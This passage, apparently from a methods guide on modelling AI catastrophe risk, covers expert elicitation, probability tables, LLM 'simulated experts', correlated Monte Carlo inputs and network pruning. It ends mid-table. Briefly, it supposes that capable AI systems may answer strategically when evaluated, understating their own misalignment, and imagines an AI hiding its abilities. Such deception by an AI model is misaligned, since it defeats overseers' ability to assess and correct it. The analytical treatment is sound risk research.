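The first step caused the most trouble in the pilot. Experts asked how well the company defended itself, how skilled the criminals were at using language models and how long they had. Some experts may have pictured a model that solves the puzzle every time, while others pictured one that needs several attempts. The organisers discarded the answers of two experts who had misread the question. For the easiest puzzle, one expert went from 75% to 30% after the discussion, which looks more like a corrected misreading than a change of mind.

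The same thing could happen in the four-node example. Suppose five experts estimate the chance of catastrophe if AI is misaligned and there are no strong restrictions, which the table sets at 0.4. Their first answers, invented like the rest of the example, are 0.05, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.95, with an average of 0.44. They then discuss their answers and learn that the expert who said 0.95 was counting any accident that kills thousands of people, while the one who said 0.05 had assumed that companies would always switch a bad system off in time. Their second answers are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, with an average of 0.40. This lowers the overall probability of catastrophe from 9.7% to 8.9%.

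An alternative to a plain average is to convert each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), take the geometric mean and convert back. For the second answers, this gives 0.37 instead of 0.40, and a total of 8.4%. The choice of method makes little difference here but a large one when experts are orders of magnitude apart. For example, the plain average of 0.01% and 10% is about 5%, while the odds method gives 0.3%.

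Discussion can also produce agreement that depends on who is in the group. Murray and colleagues split their experts into two groups to keep conversations manageable. On the second-hardest puzzle, which took the fastest human team about four hours, three members of one group started at 40%, 55% and 60% and finished at 55%, 60% and 60%. In the other group, both of those who answered finished at 33%. The first group reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model this good would help them greatly. The second thought that real malware work is messier than the puzzles. If the organisers had run only one of these groups, they would have seen near-agreement and could easily have taken it as a sign that the experts knew the answer.

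Across both groups, the experts put the chance of success at 30–35% with the models of early 2025 and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. These figures are rough because only seven people answered for every puzzle, with 15 minutes for each. The experts' disagreement is more useful than the figures. Murray and colleagues point out that more puzzles of the same kind would not settle it, because the experts disagree about what solving a puzzle implies.

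### When the table gets too long

Every yes-or-no parent added to a node doubles its table, because each existing row splits in two. Five parents produce 32 rows, and ten produce 1,024. If an expert gives four answers per row in each of two rounds, a single five-parent node needs 256 judgements. Many of the rows would describe situations that nobody has thought about.

A shortcut called noisy-OR avoids most of this work. It assumes that each cause has its own chance of producing the effect, independently of the others, and that the effect fails to occur only if every cause that is present fails to produce it. One more number, the leak, covers causes that the model leaves out. If the causes present have strengths p₁, p₂ and so on, and the leak is l, then

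P(effect) = 1 − (1 − l) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

Take node R, strong restrictions on AI, and give it five parents instead of one. All the strengths are invented.

| Possible cause of restrictions | Chance that it brings them about by itself |
|---|---|
| A serious public incident (W) | 0.45 |
| Another major power restricts AI first | 0.30 |
| A mass public campaign | 0.20 |
| A whistleblower's disclosure | 0.10 |
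| A change of government | 0.10 |
| Anything else (the leak) | 0.02 |

Six numbers now replace 32, or five if the modeller drops the leak. If there has been an incident and another power has acted, but none of the other causes is present, then

P(R) = 1 − 0.98 × 0.55 × 0.70 = 0.62.

With all five causes present the result is 0.76. The modeller can compute the other thirty rows in the same way.

This also checks the original table, which gave restrictions a probability of 0.5 after an incident and 0.1 otherwise. The 0.1 had to cover all the other reasons for restricting AI. If each of the four new causes is present 12% of the time, independently of the others and of incidents, the longer model gives 0.505 after an incident and 0.10 otherwise, almost the same as the original values.

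Noisy-OR fails when the effect of one cause depends on another. A modeller who used it for node C in the four-node example would treat "misaligned AI" and "no restrictions" as separate causes of catastrophe. Misaligned AI would have a strength of 0.1, its probability of causing catastrophe with restrictions in place. The absence of restrictions causes nothing by itself, so its strength would be zero. The formula would then give 0.1 for the two together rather than 0.4, which would reduce the overall probability of catastrophe from 8.9% to 3%. Node C has only two parents, so the modeller should fill in all four rows of its probability table instead.

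Leaving out the leak also affects a model's estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, from SaferAI, uses OR gates for attackers who can try several routes. It sets the leak to zero for simplicity, while acknowledging that the gates may not include every route. An attack by an unlisted route then has no chance of success in the model, which lowers its estimates.

### Superforecasters on Carlsmith's premises

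Getting skilled forecasters to estimate even a chain with one number per step is expensive. Open Philanthropy, the funder where Carlsmith worked, recommended a $231,000 contract for the forecasting company Good Judgment to have superforecasters review his report. The reviewers made their own predictions for the questions he had answered, and also estimated directly how likely artificial general intelligence was to cause human extinction or permanently curtail humanity's potential.

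Asking reviewers for both the probability of each premise and a direct estimate of the overall risk lets us check whether their answers are consistent. If a reviewer's six premises multiply to 4% but the same reviewer puts the overall risk at 0.5%, either at least one of the numbers isn't what the reviewer believes, or the two questions differ. Carlsmith's chain stops in 2070 and covers only power-seeking by deployed systems, so the answer to a direct question that includes more routes to disaster could reasonably be higher.

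The test works only within each person's answers. Suppose three reviewers assign probabilities to two premises. The first gives 0.9 and 0.2, the second 0.2 and 0.9, and the third 0.5 and 0.5. The median for each premise is 0.5, and the medians multiply to 0.25. But the reviewers' own products are 0.18, 0.18 and 0.25, with a median of 0.18. A group can therefore look inconsistent when every member is consistent, because someone took the medians before multiplying. Anyone comparing a panel with Carlsmith's 5% should multiply each member's probabilities first, then summarise the products.

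### What current surveys measure

A modeller who cannot run an elicitation might use a published estimate instead. Three estimates from 2026 show why the modeller should first check exactly what question was asked.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the ninth survey of a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, who answered between 19 May and 10 June. The central question was about an AI-related catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. Forecasters answered it for a world of slow AI progress up to 2030, where AI is a capable assistant, and for a world of rapid progress, where AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

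Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* describes a survey in which researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over 2025 to 2030. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if companies and organisations carry on as they are.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) compares language models' answers to a survey question with those of AI researchers. Kauk put the question to 241 models in November, and 1,321 researchers had answered it in a 2023 survey.

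| Who answered | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute panel (median), slow progress | AI-related death of over 10% of humanity within five years | By 2030, 2050, 2100 | 0.08%, 1%, 2% |
| The same experts, rapid progress | The same | By 2030, 2050, 2100 | 1%, 5%, 10% |
| 272 experts, as reported by Axios | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts" | 2025–2030 | 21.5% for the highest-rated risk |
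| 241 language models (median), from Kauk | Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None given | 10% |
| 1,321 AI researchers (median), from the 2023 survey | The same | None given | 5% |

The estimates in the first and third rows both cover the period to 2030 but differ by a factor of more than 250, probably mostly because the surveys define the event differently. One threshold is a tenth of humanity, or over 800 million people, while a $100 billion loss that kills nobody meets the other. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave that a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens, a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16%, which is close to the other survey's 21.5%. The comparison is rough because it multiplies medians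 and the thresholds for deaths are still far apart, but it suggests that the two groups of experts may disagree much less than the table implies.

The 24 risks also overlap. The top two are AI with dangerous capabilities, at 21.5%, and the use of AI for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, at 21%. The same disaster could fall under both, so adding the percentages would double-count it.

The panel's conditional forecasts of catastrophe could fill two rows of a probability table conditioned on the pace of AI progress. Calculating an overall probability also requires credences for slow, intermediate and rapid progress. Rapid progress raises the median expert's forecast fivefold for 2050 and 2100 but more than twelvefold for 2030, so the effect of pace depends on the forecast date.

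Only the last two rows report answers to the same question, and which group's estimate is higher depends on whether we compare medians or means. The language models' median is twice the researchers', but the researchers' mean is higher (16.2% against 10.2%) because some researchers gave very high answers. The question gives no date, so neither group's estimates fit a model that ends in 2070 or 2100.

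### From benchmark scores to losses

Researchers also cannot use borrowed headline figures to predict what would happen if AI systems became better at a particular task. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* ties each probability in a model to something researchers can measure.

The method has six steps. First, analysts choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. For cyberattacks this produced 560 combinations, which they had to cut drastically. Second, they break each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. They then divide the chance of success by stage of the attack. Third, they estimate every factor for a world without useful AI, mainly from historical data, and have a specialist review the numbers. As a test, they falsified three of the twelve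 probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three.

The fourth step is to choose indicators, which in practice are benchmarks. In the fifth, experts work through about five benchmark tasks of rising difficulty for each factor. For each task, they estimate the factor's value assuming that an AI system can solve that task more than nine times in ten but usually fails at anything harder. These estimates form a curve from benchmark score to probability, so analysts can look up a new system without assembling the experts again. The last step combines all the estimates, with their ranges, into a distribution of yearly losses.

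Small changes compound in such a model because it multiplies the four factors. If AI raises each one by 20% (an invented figure), expected losses slightly more than double, since 1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In seven of them, AI at the level of October 2025 raised expected losses above the baseline. The team found that the increases came mostly from more attacks in some scenarios and from better or more damaging attacks in others.

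The human estimates covered only one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses, but still took a lot of work. The team invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The scenario has ten factors with five tasks for each, so every expert had to give 50 best guesses, each with a range and a reason, and then revise them after a discussion led by superforecasters. According to the methodology paper, this process can take up to a month of part-time work per model. To save effort, the team did not ask about steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time without AI.

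Experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their estimates of quantities spread further apart as the benchmark tasks got harder. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently overlooking the baseline. Another gave the same figure for every task. The team also checked whether experts whose answers were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they should if they take disagreement seriously. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38, so some of the ranges are weak evidence of how much the expert knows.

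Some of the factors are also only weakly linked to the indicators. The team used two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, the latter a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities. Neither tests the ability to deceive people, which is central to the amateur phishing scenario, so the estimators had to infer persuasive skill from hacking skill. Yet that scenario showed the largest increase in risk from the AI available at the time. The team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions.

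Applying the method to loss of control would be harder still. A world without AI has no misaligned AI, so the experts would have no historical baseline comparable to the 25% that anchored the malware estimates.

### Language models as simulated experts

Since nine experts could cover only one of the nine scenarios, the SaferAI team used language models for the other eight. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five imaginary cybersecurity specialists, such as the leader of a team that tests companies' defences by attacking them. Each simulated expert analysed the benchmark task, proposed an estimate, looked for over- or underconfidence and gave a final answer. The team averaged the five answers. It dropped the second round, which had not improved the estimates, and asked one human expert to check the results for implausible values.

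The nine scenarios need thousands of estimates, which a language model can produce without months of specialists' time. In the ransomware scenario, where the team could compare simulated experts with human ones, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Switching between two benchmarks that measure the same kind of skill changed the simulated experts' answers by at most 3.6 percentage points.

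Agreement was much worse elsewhere. For quantities, the simulated experts' figures were up to 70% lower, and because the model multiplies its factors, the human estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times theirs. The simulated experts sometimes gave AI less effect when it could solve harder tasks, which makes no sense if it can also solve all the easier ones. In two scenarios they even implied that AI reduces the risk, partly because they expected the tools of the time to mislead attackers or slow them down. Their estimates also fell because they often replaced a wide, lopsided baseline range with a narrow, symmetrical one, which lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same. The count of seven scenarios out of nine is therefore partly an artifact of how the simulated experts set their ranges.

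Matching human experts is a limited achievement when the humans disagree. In earlier tests, the simulated experts closely followed one of two human groups, and they tend to side with the more conservative people. Jackson and colleagues note that the split between the human groups makes the human baseline uncertain too. Nobody has yet checked such estimates against real outcomes, so a simulated expert can be coherent, stable and close to a human panel while both are wrong.

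Asking more simulated experts helps little, because they share a source. If the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.8 (an invented figure), the average of five is about as reliable as 1.2 independent experts, and the average of fifty is no more reliable than 1.25. Kauk's results suggest that strong dependence is realistic even across different models. The middle 90% of the 241 models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 70%. 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written. A modeller who adds the models' answers to a human survey may be counting that survey twice.

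Averaging repeated answers from a language model reduces one kind of noise. When Kauk asked only once, differences between models and settings accounted for about half of the variation in answers, and the rest was variation between runs. When Kauk took the mean of five runs, those differences accounted for 85%. So anyone who uses a language model as an estimator should ask it several times, but should not count the repeated answers as the views of separate experts.

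Using AI to assess AI is also circular. Jackson and colleagues warn that more capable systems may recognise when people are evaluating them, and that their answers may become biased or strategic. How serious this is depends on the node. A language model has no obvious reason to misstate how often a stolen password works, and analysts can compare some of its answers with incident data. The problem is more serious for node M in the four-node example, which is whether advanced AI is misaligned and seeks power. A misaligned system might have reason to give a low probability, so a low answer would be poor evidence that M is false.

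For now, simulated experts are best suited to preparatory work. They can expose ambiguous questions before a human panel sees them, and they can estimate routine probabilities that have a historical baseline. This leaves the scarce specialists free for the estimates that need them, including quantities without an upper limit and nodes about AI systems' own goals.

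## Computing the answer and its uncertainty

With one number in every row, a modeller can calculate the total for a small network by hand. But those numbers are uncertain. In the previous section's invented panel, the experts' estimates still ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 after their discussion, and the four-node example uses only the average, 0.4. The resulting 8.9% doesn't show how much the total would change if the expert at 0.1 or the one at 0.7 were right.

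### Drawing the inputs at random

Monte Carlo simulation carries this uncertainty through to the result. The modeller replaces each uncertain number with a range or a curve of possible values. A computer then draws a value for each one, computes the total, and repeats the process thousands of times. The totals form a distribution, and the modeller can read off its mean, median and width.

Suppose that in the four-node example the probability of misaligned AI could be anything from 0.1 to 0.5, and the probability of catastrophe with misaligned AI and no restrictions anything from 0.1 to 0.7. Every value within a range is equally likely, and the other seven numbers stay fixed. (These ranges are invented, like everything else in the example.) One run might draw 0.2 and 0.6, which gives

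0.2 × (0.34 × 0.1 + 0.66 × 0.6) = 0.086, or 8.6%.

The next run might draw 0.45 and 0.2, which gives 7.5%. Over many runs the mean settles at 8.9%, the same as before. The median is just under 8%, and nine runs in ten give a result between 2.5% and 19%.

More runs reduce random sampling error, but not the error from a badly chosen range. Halving the sampling error takes four times as many runs.

### When uncertain inputs move together

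The simulation above draws its two numbers independently, so a high value for one doesn't make a high value for the other more likely. But the two may be related. Someone who has underestimated how capable AI will become may have underestimated both how likely it is to seek power and how hard it would be to stop. If the two numbers always sit at the same point in their ranges, so that 0.5 comes with 0.7 and 0.1 with 0.1, the mean rises from 8.9% to 10.3%, even though neither range has changed.

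The effect grows quickly with the number of factors. Take a chain as long as Carlsmith's, with six factors to multiply, and suppose we know so little that each could be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the factors are independent, the mean of the product is

(1/2)⁶ = 1/64, or 1.6%.

The median is much lower, about 0.34%, because a single factor near zero makes the whole product tiny and no other factor can make up for it by exceeding 1. If all six factors always take the same value, x, the product is x⁶, and its average over all values of x from 0 to 1 is 1/7, or 14.3%. Some of the factors might instead move together, which is a case between these extremes.

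| How the six factors are related | Mean of the product | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 1.6% | 0.34% |
| Three pairs, with one shared value per pair | 3.7% | 0.48% |
| Two groups of three, with one shared value per group | 6.3% | 0.65% |
| All six equal | 14.3% | 1.6% |

Changing the assumption about correlation can raise the mean by a factor of nine, which is more than a change to any single input can. If we became certain that one of the six conditions would hold, its factor would go to 1 and the mean would only double, to 3.1%. The mean is higher than that, at 4.1%, even if the factors share a value in only one run out of five and are independent in the rest.

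The general rule for two uncertain quantities x and y is

mean of xy = (mean of x) × (mean of y) + covariance of x and y,

where the covariance is positive if x and y tend to be high together and zero if they are independent.

Carlsmith's chain has this problem too. His credences are conditional, so multiplying them is correct, but a modeller who puts a range around each one also has to consider whether their errors are correlated. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume independent parameters, and that this is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection, so a modeller who underrates its ability at one stage of an attack will probably underrate it at the next.

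Dependence between the events themselves can mislead in a similar way. *What are the odds?* (2025) makes this point about the four survival stories of Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, treating them as layers of protection. If layers tend to be missing together, a model may count four when there are effectively only two. In the earlier 24% example, if the stories form two pairs, and the stories in each pair hold or fail together, the risk is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%.

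### The 1.6% estimate in "Dissolving AI Risk"

Bates's essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* is the best-known attempt to apply simulation to Carlsmith's argument. It was entered in a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic funder. The fund put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if artificial general intelligence (AGI) is built, and said an estimate of, for example, 3% would make it change direction.

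Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. His questions followed Carlsmith's chain, but they assumed that AGI had been built, dropped the 2070 deadline and separated AI that escapes control from AI that someone deliberately uses to cause a catastrophe. The average answers to the six questions multiply to 18.7%, reasonably close to the 23.2% that respondents gave when he asked them directly for the overall risk.

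He then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one picked a random respondent's answer to the first question, another random respondent's answer to the second, and so on, then multiplied the six answers. Averaged using the odds method from the previous section, the results come to 1.6%. The risk was below 3% in 51% of the simulations, so Bates concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is under 3%. Around 5% of the simulations gave a risk of 50% or more.

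The low figure comes from the same asymmetry as the low median in the six-factor case. Four draws of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and even a sixth draw of 100% can't raise the product. To check that the method doesn't produce low numbers by itself, Bates varied Carlsmith's credences by no more than 1% and got almost the same answer as Carlsmith.

Bates's other checks gave less support to the headline claims. When he used only the self-described experts, or an adjusted set of estimates from Carlsmith and his reviewers, just 35–40% of the simulations fell below 3%, so "more likely than not" fails on both alternative datasets. The 1.6% also depends on a few very low answers, and it rose to about 7% when he removed extreme responses.

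Bates acknowledges that assuming independence is a weakness, calling the method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". His survey allows a rough test of how much this matters, because each person's six answers can be kept together instead of shuffled with other people's. When Bates kept them together, the odds-based figure rose from 1.6% to 2.3% and the ordinary mean rose from about 9.6% to about 17%, though the two versions are not perfectly comparable because some people had skipped questions. Respondents who were pessimistic about one premise tended to be pessimistic about others, and shuffling removed that pattern. There is a case for removing it if it reflects temperament, but if it reflects a view of how AI development works that links several premises, shuffling discards part of what the respondents believe.

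It is also unclear what Bates's distribution represents. He describes each simulation as a possible world, but the inputs are opinions. Suppose two respondents both answer 50% when he asks whether alignment will be hard. One thinks it depends on events nobody can foresee, while the other thinks there is already a fact of the matter, which researchers could discover next year, but has no idea what it is. The survey records the same number for both. Anyone can also split a probability into "worlds" however they like. The 8.9% in the four-node example could equally be described as an even chance of being in a world where the probability is 1% or one where it is 16.8%.

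Bates has a good reply when the split corresponds to something real. He imagines a homeowner who believes her house has a 10% chance of catching fire each year, and then learns that one local electrician did terrible work. Houses he wired have a 50% chance of fire, and the others have 1%. She should stop planning for 10% and find out who wired hers. For AI, Bates thinks the most useful thing to find out is whether people could contain a system that was trying to take over. His experts also differed most from the full sample here, giving such a system a 76% chance of permanently disempowering humanity, against 57% for all respondents. The argument supports research into that question whether or not the 1.6% is right.

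### Which average a decision needs

The 1.6% is too low an estimate of the overall risk, even if we accept Bates's simulations. If 5% of possible worlds have a risk of at least 50%, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall risk, which is already more than 1.6%.

The ordinary mean is the correct summary of a probability that varies across possible worlds. Suppose half of the houses an insurer covers have a 2% chance of burning down and the other half have a 40% chance. The insurer will pay out on about 21% of its policies. The odds method gives 10%, and an insurer that set its premiums by that figure would go bankrupt. The odds method can be appropriate for combining several people's guesses about one quantity, as in the expert panels of the previous section. Bates used it at the next step, on a distribution that he interpreted as a range of worlds. The ordinary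 mean of his simulations is about 9.6%, which is six times his headline figure and much closer to the fund's 15%.

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, by Martin, Chrisman and Englander, explains why Bates's method works for the Fermi paradox but not for Carlsmith's question. Bates took the method from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord on the paradox, which is the puzzle that we see no alien civilisations although plausible estimates suggest there should be many. If a coin toss decided between ten billion civilisations and none, the average would be five billion, but there would still be a 50% chance of none. The paradox is about how likely it is that the number is zero, and spreading out the inputs changes that probability. Carlsmith was already estimating a probability, so a coin toss between a 20% risk and no risk is a 10% risk.

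Widening the spread around each of Carlsmith's own credences lowers the median of their product from 5% to about 0.75% but hardly changes the mean. A large change in the mean would be odd, because being less sure about the world doesn't make it safer.

Now suppose that survival, rather than catastrophe, depends on six conditions all holding, and that we again know nothing about any of them. If we give each condition a probability of exactly one half, the risk of catastrophe is 98.4%. If we instead spread each probability evenly from 0 to 1, the median risk rises to 99.7% and the mean stays at 98.4%. Uncertainty lowers the median in the earlier model and raises it in this one, so a median on its own reflects how someone arranged the premises as much as it reflects AI.

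### The Analytica model

Martin, Chrisman and Englander's demonstration comes from an interactive model they built for the MTAIR project in Analytica, a program for drawing and computing influence diagrams. Users set a slider for each of Carlsmith's six premises and see the resulting probability. They can also load the estimates of the people who reviewed Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy.

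The model represents the reviewers' disagreement by fitting a probability distribution to their answers on each premise. It centres each distribution on the reviewers' median and fits it in log-odds, which keeps every sampled probability between 0 and 1. It then repeatedly draws one probability from each of the six distributions, independently, and multiplies them. Half of the resulting products are below 1%, and a tenth are above 15%.

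Martin and colleagues interpret this as the variation in expert opinion, with a 50% chance that an expert would put the risk below 1%. That interpretation is doubtful, because they also give 9.15% as the median for the actual reviewers. The simulation combines one reviewer's optimism with another's doubts, even though each reviewer's own estimates are related. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are probably correlated and that their model ignores the correlation. If the correlations are mostly positive, as they seem to be in Bates's survey, the model's mean is too low as well.

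The model's other main feature is for people who can't find a flaw in Carlsmith's argument but still don't trust it. Working through premises like his is an "inside view". Taking an "outside view" means judging a claim by how others of the same general kind have fared, and the result depends on which kind one picks. Predictions of human extinction and long-range forecasts about technology both have poor records. But more intelligent species have often displaced less intelligent ones, which suggests that building a rival to ourselves is dangerous.

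Users rate how strongly such considerations point to catastrophe, from 0 to 1, and choose how much weight each view gets. The model outputs the inside-view probability, the outside-view probability and a combination of the two. Suppose the inside view gives 8.9%, as in the four-node example, and the outside view gives 2%. A plain weighted average is 7.2% if the inside view counts three times as much, and about 5.5% if they count equally. Participants in a later workshop on the model preferred equal weights, which gave the outside view more influence than the default settings did.

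Stating this kind of scepticism openly is useful because people can then argue about how large it should be. But no data determine the weights, and users may count the same doubt twice. A user who has already lowered a premise's probability because abstract arguments often fail should not also apply the full outside-view discount to the total.

### Running several models

All of these calculations vary the numbers but keep the list of premises fixed, so they don't account for uncertainty about the model's structure. One remedy is to build several models and compare them. Many participants in the 2026 workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe expected the field to need this.

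The right model depends on the question. A regulator deciding whether a system has crossed a limit needs a model that is most reliable around that limit, and may want cautious assumptions that give an upper bound on the risk. Someone choosing between safeguards needs a model that includes the causal routes those safeguards would block, and can often manage with a lower bound. Many existing models provide only lower bounds because they leave out some scenarios.

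The other reason is that a group of models, called an ensemble, shows which assumptions matter. For example, the original four-node model gives an 8.9% chance of catastrophe. The version from the section on structure, in which researchers may solve misalignment before catastrophe strikes, gives 6.0%. A third version adds a 3% chance (invented) of catastrophe when AI is not misaligned, for instance through terrorism, and gives 11.0%. The average of the three is 8.6%, close to the original. The spread is more informative, since it shows that allowing for a solution in time lowers the answer by about three percentage points, while adding catastrophes without misalignment raises it by about two.

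Weather forecasters go further with Bayesian model averaging, which gives more weight to models that have predicted well. If two models start with equal weight, and one gives a 60% chance to what then happens while the other gives it 20%, their new weights are 75% and 25%. Forecasters can update the weights every day. Models of AI catastrophe have no such track record, so their weights would have to come from judgement or from how well the models predict smaller events.

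Agreement between models supports their answer only if the models could have disagreed. If ten variations on Carlsmith's chain all sample their premises independently, they will all contain any error that the independence assumption causes. A better ensemble would include at least one model in which catastrophe requires many things to go wrong, and at least one in which any of many failures is enough to cause it.

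### Alternatives to a single probability

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that a more basic problem is using probability at all when the uncertainty comes mostly from ignorance rather than randomness. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology who also co-wrote the workshop report, gives the example of estimating how likely a die is to land on a star when you have seen one side with a star and two blank sides, and know nothing about the other three.

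One answer is 1/3, since a third of the sides you have seen have stars. But you know of a star on only one of the six sides, and Lohn calls this 1/6 the Belief in a star. As many as four sides could have stars, so its Plausibility is 4/6. The gap between the two figures measures your ignorance. If you had seen all six sides, both would equal the probability. These terms come from Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical treatment of evidence that dates from the 1970s.

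The distinction could change what people think they are arguing about when they disagree about AI. Lohn takes the worried specialists and the sceptics from *Roots of Disagreement*, using probabilities of catastrophe of 25% and 0.1% respectively. Both groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%. The sceptics might think there is substantial evidence against catastrophe, while the specialists think little is known either way. In that case, more argument about the evidence for catastrophe would not resolve their disagreement. Nobody asked the two groups the questions that would test this, and Lohn presents it only as a mathematical possibility. He thinks their stated reasons suggest that their Beliefs do differ.

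The drawback of the approach is that an analyst has to make extra choices when combining experts. If one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain, the analyst first has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean, and then choose a rule for handling conflict between the two experts. Dempster's rule discards the conflicting part and scales up the rest, while Yager's rule counts the conflicting part as ignorance.

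| What the experts' remaining certainty means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't know | Either | 32% | 100% |
| They are certain there will be no catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| They are certain there will be no catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

The combined Belief varies by a factor of ten, although the experts' certainty in catastrophe is the same in every row. Lohn accepts that this is an important shortcoming. He adds that experts have had more practice with probabilities than with his alternatives, and that the alternatives may be no more accurate. His main aim is to communicate risk better.

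A defender of probability could also reply that a distribution can represent ignorance. The die has one, two, three or four stars, and we could give each possibility a credence. Lohn objects that such a distribution imposes a structure that the evidence rarely justifies. That is fair, but the structure makes a choice possible. Someone offered a ticket for 40p that wins £1 on a star can compare 40p with a probability of 1/3 and decline. With only a range from 1/6 to 4/6, they can't tell whether to buy it. The legislator from the first section, who votes for restrictions if the risk exceeds 0.5%, could not decide either with a Belief of 0.05% and a Plausibility of 50%.

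Lohn's practical recommendation avoids most of these drawbacks. Policymakers would still ask experts for a probability, but would also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. A modeller could put the probability in the network's table and use the other two answers to decide how wide a range to draw from.

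## Removing nodes and links, and what is lost

A smaller model needs fewer estimates and is easier for other people to check, so modellers look for nodes and links they can remove. Exact pruning removes them without changing the answer the modeller wants, while approximate pruning changes that answer a little to make the model simpler. Both can worsen the model's answers to other questions that nobody thought to check.

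### Exact pruning

Suppose someone wants only the chance of strong restrictions, P(R), from the four-node example, whose numbers are all invented. They can delete node C and its four numbers without changing P(R). Nobody has observed whether a catastrophe happens, so the calculation sums over C's two states, whose probabilities add up to 1, and this only multiplies everything else by 1. A node is "barren" if neither it nor any of its descendants has been observed or asked about. Baker and Boult (2013), in *Pruning Bayesian Networks for Efficient Computation*, prove that a modeller can keep deleting barren nodes without changing the answers of interest. If the question is P(M) and there are no observations, this removes everything except M and its probability of 0.3.

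Observations allow further deletions. If an incident has happened and the question is how likely restrictions are now, M is also irrelevant, because it influences R only through W, which is already known. The answer is 0.5, and none of the other eight numbers affects it. The general test, called d-separation, checks whether the observations block every path along which information could travel between two nodes. *d-Separation* (2013) uses the test to find nodes whose tables a modeller could fill with arbitrary numbers without changing the answer.

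Baker and Boult point out that experts can skip estimating those numbers only if no question ever needs them. Suppose the example had a fifth node, a leaked document showing that an AI system hid its abilities, with a probability of 0.5 if AI is misaligned and 0.1 if not. The node is barren until a document leaks. Once one does, the credence in M rises from 0.30 to 0.68 and the chance of catastrophe from 8.9% to 20%, but a model without the node can't produce this update.

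A modeller can "sum out" a node in the middle of a network, even though it is not barren, by averaging over its states and storing the result in the nodes it influenced. Summing out W gives R the two probabilities calculated in the first section, P(R | M) = 0.34 and P(R | not M) = 0.18.

An arrow now runs directly from M to R, the model has seven numbers instead of nine, and P(C) is still exactly 8.94%. News of restrictions still raises the credence in M to 0.45. But nobody can use the model to learn from an incident, because it no longer has a node for one. The model is also harder to revise, because someone who decides that governments would react to an incident with probability 0.8 has to recover the deleted numbers to find that 0.34 should become 0.52.

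Summing out a node can make a model larger. If one hidden yes-or-no cause influences five yes-or-no conditions that have no other connection, the model needs eleven probabilities. Once the cause is summed out, the five conditions all depend on one another and the model needs thirty-one. Competition between AI developers may be a cause of this kind, so a modeller may want to keep it as a node even if nobody asks about it.

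How much a modeller can remove therefore depends on the questions and the observations. Lin and Druzdzel (2013), in *Computational Advantages of Relevance Reasoning in Bayesian Belief Networks*, tested this on a medical network with 360 nodes, entering ten randomly chosen findings in each of 50 cases. They divided the network into smaller, overlapping parts, each relevant to a few nodes, and could then update every node about twenty times faster on average. When they wanted only some of the answers, updating was almost a thousand times faster. They note that in a very densely connected network, every node may be relevant to every other.

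### Cutting an arrow

Approximate pruning removes something that does matter, in the hope that it matters little. In the four-node example, a modeller might cut the arrow from W to R and give restrictions their overall probability, 0.228, whether or not there has been an incident. The chance of catastrophe becomes

0.3 × (0.228 × 0.1 + 0.772 × 0.4) = 0.099, or 9.9%.

An error of one percentage point looks acceptable when experts disagree by far more. But suppose an incident then happens. In the full model, this raises the credence in M to 0.5625 and the chance of restrictions to 0.5, so the chance of catastrophe is

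0.5625 × (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.141, or 14.1%.

In the cut model, the incident is still evidence of misalignment but no longer prompts governments to act. The result is 0.5625 × (0.228 × 0.1 + 0.772 × 0.4), or 18.7%.

Cutting the arrow from M to W instead, and giving incidents their overall probability of 0.32, produces the same 9.9%. An incident then still prompts restrictions but is no longer evidence of misalignment, so observing one makes catastrophe seem less likely.

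| Version of the model | Numbers needed | P(C) | P(C) after an incident | P(R) after an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 9 | 8.9% | 14.1% | 0.5 |
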